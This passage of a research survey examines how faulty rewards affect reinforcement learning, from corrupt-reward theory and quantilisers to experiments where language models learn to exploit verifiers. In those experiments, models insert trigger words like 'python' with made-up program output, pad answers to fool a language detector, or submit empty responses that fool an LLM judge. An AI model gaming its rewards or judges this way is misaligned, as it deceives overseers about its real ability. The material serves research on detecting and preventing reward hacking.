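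This trick fails when the tail is light. If the probability of a score above x were e⁻ˣ, each of the two changes would gain about 1 point and require a divergence of about 1.

The heavy-tail result therefore applies only when the errors can be arbitrarily large and large errors are common enough. It also shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out such policies. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example for 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35.

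Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result, however. The paper's theorem that true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens assumes that the true reward has no upper bound and that the errors are independent of it. In the paper's counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The sensor is perfect except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it adds zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But very high readings nearly always come from options in that middle range with large errors, so the true reward of the selected options stays bounded as the penalty weakens. The paper gives the limit as 0, although the stated distributions give a limit of 1.

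Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) For a true reward with variance a and an error with variance b, both normal and with covariance c, the average true reward of options that read above a high threshold m is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

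They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that the fraction is positive, because c can't be below −√(ab). Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so selecting for higher readings finds worse options even though nothing here is heavy-tailed.

They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low true rewards. Selection then drives the true reward to its minimum of zero, and surprisingly does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had called this harmful outcome the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless.

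The 100 options are another case of the strong form. No error there is larger than 1, so the heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because no option has a true value above 0.5 and the only error is on the worst one. A KL penalty can limit the damage. If the agent starts by choosing all options equally often, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient β multiplies each option's probability by exp(reading/β) and rescales. This policy picks the broken option 2.7% of the time with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0.1 and 99.6% with β = 0.05. A strong penalty works here only by restricting all learning, so it would hold back a truly better option just as much.

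### What an agent can learn from corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study errors that depend on the state. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* is the usual model of states, actions and rewards, plus a corruption function. This function takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed reward:

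observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each state always gives the same reading. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

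They measure an agent by its *regret*, the difference between its true reward and that of the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Better design can therefore reduce worst-case regret by at most a factor of two.

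The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and any behavior that raises its true reward in one world lowers it by the same amount in the other.

In the mirror image of the 100 options, 99 are still worth 0.5, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The last is worth 1, so its sensor is working perfectly. An agent that chooses the last option with probability p has a regret per try of 0.5p if the sensor is broken and 0.5(1 − p) if it works. Setting p to one half minimizes the worst-case regret at 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the option or always avoiding it.

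The theorem allows the readings to have no connection with the truth, so failure is no surprise. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that make the problem much easier:

- The designers know that some states are safe, and at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, are truly worth 0.5 or more.

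They then consider two agents. One maximises the observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that knows some states may be corrupt, treats the readings only as evidence, and maximises the expected true reward. The theorem says that for any q above 1 there are sets of possible worlds satisfying all the assumptions in which both agents have a long-run regret per step of

1 − 1/(number of risky states)

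Suppose 100 risky states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and the agent knows that at most two are corrupt. Either agent may well settle on the state with an observed reward of 1.00. But the top and bottom states could be corrupt, with their true rewards swapped. The agent would then get 0.01 per step instead of 1, a regret of 0.99. Knowing about corruption doesn't help the Bayesian agent, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt.

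This is a worst case. If the two corrupt states and their readings were random, the state with the highest reading would usually be a good choice. It is likely to be a bad choice when corruption tends to produce high readings, as in the shower and lagoon examples.

Everitt and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that an inflated reading is wrong. One remedy they propose is to let the agent receive feedback about a state while it is elsewhere, for example from a supervisor in a safe place.

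### Choosing at random among good-enough states

The other remedy, a *quantilising* agent (Taylor, 2016), needs no extra feedback. The agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. It gives up a little observed reward for a better chance of avoiding the corrupt states.

The guarantee follows from counting. With N states, at least (1 − δ)N have a true reward of δ or more, because high rewards are common. In the worst case all q corrupt states are also on the list and are truly worth 0. The expected true reward is then at least

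δ × [1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)]

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 100, the best threshold is 0.9. At least ten states qualify and at most one of them is corrupt, so the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its regret is at most 0.19. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the regret is at most about 0.06.

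The guarantee depends on many good states reaching the threshold. In the example with 99 options worth 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 includes all 100 options and gives an expected true reward of 0.495. A threshold of 0.9 includes only the broken option and gives an expected true reward of 0. An agent that sees only the readings can't tell which threshold is right.

It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent using a common exploration rule, which takes random actions some of the time, will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent with a low enough threshold picks randomly between the two states, so it ends up in the good one half the time.

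Everitt and colleagues tested this in a maze of 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and empty squares had a reward of 0.1. Each result is an average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
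| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and observed an average reward of about 0.92. Quantilising did much better, but its runs varied widely because each ended on either a good square or the corrupt one.

The results with one goal don't fit the definition of the agent. Only the goal squares and the corrupt square have observed rewards above 0.1, so all three thresholds allow the agent the same choices. An agent that picks evenly among these squares should earn an average of about 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these values, but the results of 0.133 and 0.049 with one goal are far too low to be due to chance. Perhaps the agent often failed to find the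 goal, or the code differed from the definition, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

In most tasks an agent can't earn a high reward by standing still, so it has to choose among policies. Picking at random among policies with high observed rewards may not help, since many of them could be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version of this method in which the candidate policies get their reward from separate sets of states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

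Quantilising should suit the boat race, where driving in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent willing to give up 20% of the score could choose from many policies that win.

### The assumption that separates the two results

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning finds the best policy despite wrong rewards, while Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can be sure of doing well. Wang and colleagues assume that a stochastic process generates the errors, and say that their results therefore "do not contradict" the earlier ones.

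That is correct, but randomness alone isn't what makes the rewards recoverable. The important assumption is that a given true reward has the same error probabilities in every state:

| | Same errors in every state | Errors differ between states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed errors | A sensor that always swaps 0 and 1. The known matrix corrects it exactly. | A sensor stuck at 1 in one state. No correction can recover the true reward from its readings. |
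| Random errors | The corridor sensor. Surrogate rewards are right on average. | A sensor that reads 1 on 99% of tries in one state, whatever the truth. The matrix for the other states makes this state look good. |

A fixed error can be harmless if it is the same everywhere, and a random one can mislead the agent if it isn't.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the agent knows the matrix, which rules out the mirror worlds. A sensor that is always right and one that always swaps 0 and 1 can give identical readings in two worlds with opposite true rewards, and the agent can tell these worlds apart only with knowledge from outside the readings. The majority vote doesn't need the matrix, but it assumes that the most common reading is the true one. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that their results don't matter where the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because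 designers could then define an uncorrupted reward.

### When a real sensor or verifier meets it

Errors that designers add on purpose, such as random flips that protect users' privacy, meet the assumption by construction. A faulty connection that flips one result in 20, whatever the agent did, also meets it. Other faults look random but depend on what the agent does. For example, an overloaded server that sometimes stops correct programs before they finish will stop slow programs more often than fast ones. The agent can then learn to write faster programs, which changes the FNR.

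Running a verifier twice on the same answer is a useful first test of whether its errors are random. If the verdict never changes, the errors are not drawn anew on each run. A changing verdict is less conclusive, because a language-model judge may be inconsistent and still be more likely to accept answers written in a certain style.

In language-model training, the developers choose the questions, so the model can't seek out ones with unreliable marks. Error rates can then differ between questions without reversing the direction of learning. Suppose one question has an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1, and another has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.5. J is positive for both (0.6 and 0.5), and subtracting each group's average removes each question's own FPR. But the model does choose its answers, so if some wrong answers to a question are more likely to pass than others, the assumption fails and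 training will favour those answers.

A verifier's error rates can also depend heavily on which model produces the answers and how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which judged answers without a reference solution, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a stronger one (an FPR of 0.32 versus 0.83). It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

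If a developer measured an FPR of 0.32 and an FNR of 0.1, and kept using those rates after the FPR had reached 0.83, wrong answers would get an average surrogate reward of 0.88 instead of 0. Right answers would still get 1, so the gap between them would shrink from 1 to 0.12. These measurements compare different models, though, rather than following one model through training.

When the random-noise assumption fails, the agent may exploit reward errors, but it has to find them first. In Zhang's experiments, the recurring false positives didn't become more common over 400 training steps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), however, some systematic false positives stopped a model's progress or made its accuracy collapse.

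## Experiments with errors that do not behave like random noise

Measuring how a systematic error affects training requires knowing which answers are correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* therefore used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one fault at a time to the program. It trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on the faulty marks for 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO and new questions at every step. It used the exact marks only to track the true accuracy, the FPR and the FNR throughout training.

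### Delay, plateau and collapse

Both models initially solved about a fifth of the math problems. This table shows the percentage of 500 new problems each solved on the first attempt after training with each fault. The "format" is a common way of setting off formulas in an answer.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random errors, FPR 0.5 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
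| Random errors, FNR 0.5 | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use the format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The paper says that random errors and systematic false negatives delay learning, but that the model ends up at a similar level. That fits the Qwen results well. OLMo was still 13.5 points short after training with a random FNR of 0.5, and the experiment doesn't show whether more steps would have closed the gap.

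A model can avoid systematic false negatives by changing how it answers. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so the FNR began close to 1. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers until the language detector misclassified them. After that, the verifier's marks were mostly right, and both models learned to add. If a verifier instead rejects every answer to a certain type of question, the model cannot avoid the false negatives, because no change to its answers earns a reward.

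False positives did lasting damage. If the correct answer is 79.637, a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. The models soon learned to get that close, and by about step 50 the FPR had risen to almost 1. Nearly every answer in a group then scored 1, so the group-relative advantages were 0 and learning stalled.

The "Certainly" fault also led to a plateau. It mainly made Qwen less reliable. The model still solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training on exact marks. After training with the "python" fault, it solved only 4.0% with the same number of attempts. The same three outcomes appeared with three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

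### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Either word guaranteed a reward of 1, while an ordinary attempt earned about 0.2 at the start. If one answer in ten contains either word, the average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Ordinary attempts then score below average, so training makes them rarer.

The word determined what replaced them. Models trained with the "Certainly" fault opened with that word and then worked through the sum as usual. Models trained with the "python" fault wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it.

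The paper measures this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average group-relative advantage of the answers that contain it, computed from the exact marks. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = 0.96. If the trigger appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

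To test the idea, the researchers picked about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. They trained one model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
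| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse when they were frequent. When they were rarer, they disappeared as the model improved and did no harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused a plateau even when they were rarer, because they spread along with the correct answers that contained them.

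The four examples don't fit a simple reading of Gupta and Joshi's summary, which is that the loss of accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product is −0.017 for the phrase that caused a collapse, −0.008 for the harmless one, and positive for the two that caused plateaus, so the harmless phrase falls between the damaging ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* plots the two quantities against each other without multiplying them. The sign of the conditional advantage separates plateaus from collapses, and when it is negative, the frequency determines whether the phrase does any damage. The experiment provides little evidence about very rare triggers, because even the rarest phrase appeared in one answer in twenty.

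### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

A random false positive rate of 0.5 lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. The "python" fault lowered it by 85 points, although few answers contained the word at first. The word became common only because training rewarded it.

In a more direct comparison using near misses, the researchers halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted answers slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. The new range lies entirely inside the old one, so its initial FPR is lower, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range teaches the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

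The same fault can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so the "python" fault had no effect on it. The near-miss fault hurt it more than the other two models. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. This model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses did little to make it more accurate.

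The trigger's reliability also matters. When the verifier falsely rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word. This is probably because a wrong answer containing "python" then received 0.5 on average, which ordinary attempts could beat once more than half of them were right, whereas they can never beat a guaranteed reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the direct cause, because the conditional advantage comes from the exact marks and doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the word.

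### Occasional marks from an exact verifier

Longer training doesn't repair a plateau or a collapse, so the researchers tried replacing the faulty marks with exact ones on some steps. Exact marks on every tenth step were enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With the "python" fault, accuracy still collapsed, but more slowly. Preventing the collapse took exact marks on every second step.

Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, and the FPR still rose to 1, but they learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once the faulty verifier gave every answer a 1, it had no further influence, so the models learned only from the steps with exact marks.

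### Training against language-model judges

These faults were artificial, but language-model judges also have natural weaknesses. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the only judge. Each of the ten runs produced 8,000 answers. In five runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, the paper's threshold for counting a run as collapsed. Most of the wrong answers it accepted contained no solution.

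Their threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of the answers, a milder standard than the near-total failure with "python". The false positives were also spread very unevenly across runs. The mean was 655 per run, but Gupta and Joshi give the median as 168, so a few runs account for most of the total.

The researchers fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and half were a mixture of realistic wrong answers and text that had fooled judges before. This reduced the mean number of false positives to 42 per run, and none of the ten runs collapsed. The policy's accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. On GSM8K, collapses fell from three in ten runs to none.

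The retrained judge is still vulnerable to some attacks. Gupta and Joshi report that a new search found text that fooled retrained judges from the same study 8.75% to 31% of the time. Training with another verifier, which the researchers did not retrain, collapsed in all five runs because the verifier approved solutions that broke off before reaching an answer. The size of the policy also matters. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the original judge, three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives. The larger model solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but it did not stop exploiting it completely.

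### Predicting which weakness a model will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model can only learn to exploit those it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict which one comes first. They studied 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer but that judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of false rewards per training step:

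exposure = answers per step × share of answers of this kind × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a kind of wrong answer that makes up 2% of the answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A kind that passes more often, 90% of the time, but makes up only 0.5% of the answers has an exposure of 1.2.

The researchers ran 36 training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of them the model learned to exploit its judge. In all 12, the kind of response it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That kind had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the most frequent in only two. For six more runs, the researchers chose pairs of responses whose ranking by exposure differed from their ranking by one of its two factors, acceptance rate or frequency. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on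 exposure were correct in all six runs.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. One judge marked 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and another marked 93.3% correctly, but on hard questions models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted the empty responses more often.

Exposure helps to predict which error a model will exploit first, and conditional advantage helps to predict how much harm that will do. None of the responses that Lyu and colleagues studied contains a real answer, so all of them are bad for true accuracy, but the judge accepts some more often than others. In the main arithmetic experiments, the verifier always accepted the trigger, and the difference was in whether the trigger went with correct work.

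Lyu and colleagues had to make these responses more common by adding them to an earlier stage of training. Before this preparation, only 19 of 174,760 answers belonged to one of the 14 kinds, and three runs without it showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The results show what happens once a model produces these responses, but provide little evidence about how often models start doing so by themselves. They also come from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters.

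### Leaky program tests

Not every recurring false positive leads to exploitation. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. A later project wrote about 105 extra tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests miss. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of these tasks, using the original tests in one set of five runs and only the extra tests in another.

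After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On held-out tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The false positives inflated the reward but did almost no measurable harm to the model's ability.

In Zhang's 800-step experiments with two other small models, false positives didn't take up a growing share of the rewards either. The DeepSeek experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points over the whole run, so only the DeepSeek result is strong evidence.

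The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching new ones. A check before training also predicted which tasks would produce the most false positives. The check was to sample 16 programs per task and count how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives during training.

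Zhang examined all 2,821 suspected false positives from the Qwen runs and found that only 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the rest were programs that the extra tests had rejected for other reasons, such as mistakes in the tests themselves. The leak was therefore smaller than it first appeared, but more than 1,300 programs that didn't work still received rewards.

### One question or many

The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, but a wrong program normally passes the tests of only one task. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes that this difference explains why some studies find exploitation and others don't.

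Suppose a particular wrong answer passes on a share u of the questions, the average reward on every question is V, and the model gives this wrong answer equally often everywhere. Its advantage is 1 − V on the questions where it passes and −V on the others. Averaged over all questions, that is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The model uses the same parameters for every question, so these pushes partly add up. If u is greater than V, the wrong answer tends to spread. If u is less than V, the questions where it fails keep it from spreading, even on questions where it passes. For "python", u is 1, so V can never exceed it. For a wrong program that passes on one task in 250, u is 0.004.

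Li, Pandey and Chen tested this with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to every question, which kept the FPR fixed while the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the rewarded answers. When every question had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model reached 97.4% accuracy. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%. When the model had separate parameters for each question, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

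The rise to 16.0% is uncertain because one of the ten runs had a share of 56% and most of the others stayed below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs. Sharing increased exploitation at every learning rate where training was stable, but the learning rate determined whether the wrong answers became more or less common than before training.

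The formula also helps explain why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard questions. At the start, the judges that were easy to fool accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard questions and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. A response that fools the judge 40% of the time would therefore beat the average on hard questions but not on easy ones. Even responses that beat the average on both gained less on easy questions, because GRPO gives a passing answer a smaller advantage when most answers pass.

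### Wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key also affects only one question, but unlike a leaky test, it rejects the right answer. The FNR on that question is 1, so J equals −FPR and is negative whenever the model gives the keyed answer. Zhu and Kang studied the case where the model often gives that answer. They collected wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics questions, then trained the same model with those answers as the key.

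In an earlier study's collection of supposedly wrong answer keys, 16.4% were correct or couldn't be safely classed as wrong, often because a question had several valid answers or the checker didn't recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed these and then varied the share of wrong keys. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems fell steadily as that share rose, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. At 100%, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

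The model easily matched the wrong keys. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the mistakes the model already tends to make and so discourages other answers. When the model had several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than before training.

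The forward correction of Cai and colleagues failed on these keys, even with the true error rates, because it assumes random errors. With half the keys wrong, it gives every accepted answer a weight of 0.5 and every rejected answer a weight of −0.5. It uses the same error rate for every question, so it can't reverse the signs only where the key is wrong. A right answer therefore gets 0.5 on questions with a correct key and −0.5 on the others. These weights average zero across questions, as designed. If the errors were random, they would also cancel on each question over time. With a fixed wrong key, every update on that question makes the right answer less likely and the model's own mistake more likely.

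Mistakes made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones, and the forward correction again gave no consistent improvement. Most research on noisy rewards uses much smaller models, so these results show that the damage isn't limited to small models.

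### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the model can't trigger do gradual or limited harm. This explains why studies of random flips report that models tolerate a lot of noise, while Zhu and Kang find noise destructive.

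The strongest support comes from experiments that vary the structure of the errors and their rate separately. Halving the range of accepted near misses lowered the initial FPR but made the outcome worse. In the multiplication experiments, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how much training favoured wrong answers over right ones, while the FPR explained 12%.

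The rate of errors still matters, and it can determine whether training collapses as well as how much performance is lost. When only the rate changed, the "python" fault went from causing a collapse when it worked every time to doing little harm when it worked half the time.

The survey's categories are also less clear than its conclusion. Wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes meet the survey's definition of an exploitable false positive, and the high training rewards show that the model matched them. But the survey lists them among the errors that a model can't exploit, perhaps because accuracy fell gradually and never collapsed. If researchers use the outcome of training to decide whether an error was exploitable, the category can't predict that outcome. Predictions made before training, like those of Lyu and colleagues, are a better test.

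The evidence is also narrow. Most of the training studies use mathematical tasks and Qwen models, and several central results come from a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge. The studies differ so much in their models and training budgets that Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of the effects but not their size. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. The survey found no training studies of agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Researchers know about faulty rewards for these agents only from audits of the graders.

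## Noise estimates that depend on the state and follow the policy

When a sensor is more reliable in some places than in others, each situation x needs its own two error rates:

FPR(x) = P(observed reward = 1 | true reward = 0, x)

FNR(x) = P(observed reward = 0 | true reward = 1, x)

For a robot, x is a state, possibly with an action. For a language model, x can be a question, with or without an answer. The surrogate reward still has the form (observed reward − FPR(x)) / J(x), where J(x) = 1 − FPR(x) − FNR(x).

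If the noise rates depend only on the question, correcting for them just rescales that question's group-relative advantages, so it doesn't change which answers training favours as long as J(x) is positive. The correction can stop training from rewarding one particular kind of wrong answer only if the rates also depend on the answer.

### Two rooms and four explanations

Suppose a robot can visit two rooms, D and E, each with a fixed true reward of 0 or 1. After thousands of visits, the sensor has read 1 on 80% of visits to D and 60% of visits to E. If each room can have its own error rates, four explanations fit:

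| True reward in D | True reward in E | Error rates needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | FNR of 0.2 in D and 0.4 in E |
| 1 | 0 | FNR of 0.2 in D, FPR of 0.6 in E |
| 0 | 1 | FPR of 0.8 in D, FNR of 0.4 in E |
| 0 | 0 | FPR of 0.8 in D and 0.6 in E |

All four predict the same frequencies, so more visits don't help. Requiring J to be positive in both rooms doesn't help either, because the data from each room show only one of its two rates, and the other could be close to zero. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues are a general version of this problem.

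An extra assumption can determine whether E is good or bad, but the answer depends on which assumption we make. If both rooms share one matrix and J is positive, only the second explanation is possible, so E is bad. If instead every error rate is below one half, only the first is possible, so E is good. The readings fit both assumptions equally well.

Research on noisy labels uses several assumptions of this kind. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) calls the shared matrix the most common one and lists a limit on the error rates among the alternatives. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) assumes that similar examples have similar matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for blurred photographs but a poor fit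 for a judge that accepts any answer containing a certain word, since two nearly identical answers can then have very different error rates.

Repeated marks can sometimes replace such an assumption. The theorem in *InstanT* that three noisy labels are enough applies even when every example has its own matrix. But it doesn't apply to room D, where all the readings come from a single true reward. It requires a mixture of good and bad outcomes with the same error rates, such as many answers to one question, each marked three times. The three marks must also be independent given the true reward, which they aren't if the judge repeats its mistakes.

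### Learning the rates from a little clean feedback

Trusted checks are the most direct way to choose between the explanations. One check in each room would be enough. With a language model, most answers appear only once, so checks on some answers have to provide information about others.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, train a reward model on many noisy marks and a few clean ones. Each mark is a 0 or 1 for a single answer, like a user's click or "like". The method has two stages:

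1. A language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small network uses that list to predict FPR(x) and FNR(x).
2. The surrogate formula converts each noisy mark into a corrected one.
3. An optimal-transport calculation finds the cheapest way to match the corrected examples to the clean ones. A match costs more if the two answers are dissimilar or their marks differ. The network adjusts its predicted rates to lower the total cost.
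4. In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy marks with the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues, using each answer's own predicted rates.

Pan and colleagues tested on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped the other marks with probabilities that depended on the answer. The table gives R² on clean test data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. TrainRef, which also uses clean examples, was the strongest of the other methods.

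| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for everything | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The second row shows how much is lost by using a single rate, but it also forces the FPR and FNR to be equal, so the comparison combines two simplifications. CleanRM did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any dataset. The main comparison also omits a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, which would show how much the noisy marks add.

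Better reward models led to better policies. Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test when it used CleanRM's rewards, 0.749 with TrainRef's and 0.665 without correction.

It is less clear why the first stage works. A corrected mark is always at most 0 or at least 1. If mismatch is measured by the squared difference between marks, the uncorrected marks are never further from the clean ones than the corrected ones are, whichever examples the calculation pairs up. Predicting no errors at all would then minimize the mismatch, though the method also rescales the mismatches within each batch, which can change this. The proof that the predicted rates converge to the true ones avoids the problem by using the average reading for good and bad answers separately, but the noisy data doesn't contain those averages.

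The proof also assumes that J(x) is positive everywhere and that every noisy example has clean examples of both good and bad answers close to it. The first condition fails if some word guarantees a reward, because J is then 0 for answers containing that word. The second fails if the policy starts writing answers unlike any in the clean set, because the network then has no similar clean examples on which to base its predicted rates.

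### Replacing a suspect answer key with the majority answer

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents *Online Label Refinement*, a method that needs no clean data. It uses only the questions, an answer key with some wrong entries and the answers the model produces during training.

They call a wrong answer key *inactive* if the model never gives that answer. Every attempt then scores 0, so the question provides no training signal. If the model sometimes gives that answer, the key is *active*, and training rewards the mistake.

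In each pass through the data (an epoch), the method finds the most common of the model's answers to each question and records its share. After the first five epochs, it replaces the key with this majority answer if two conditions hold:

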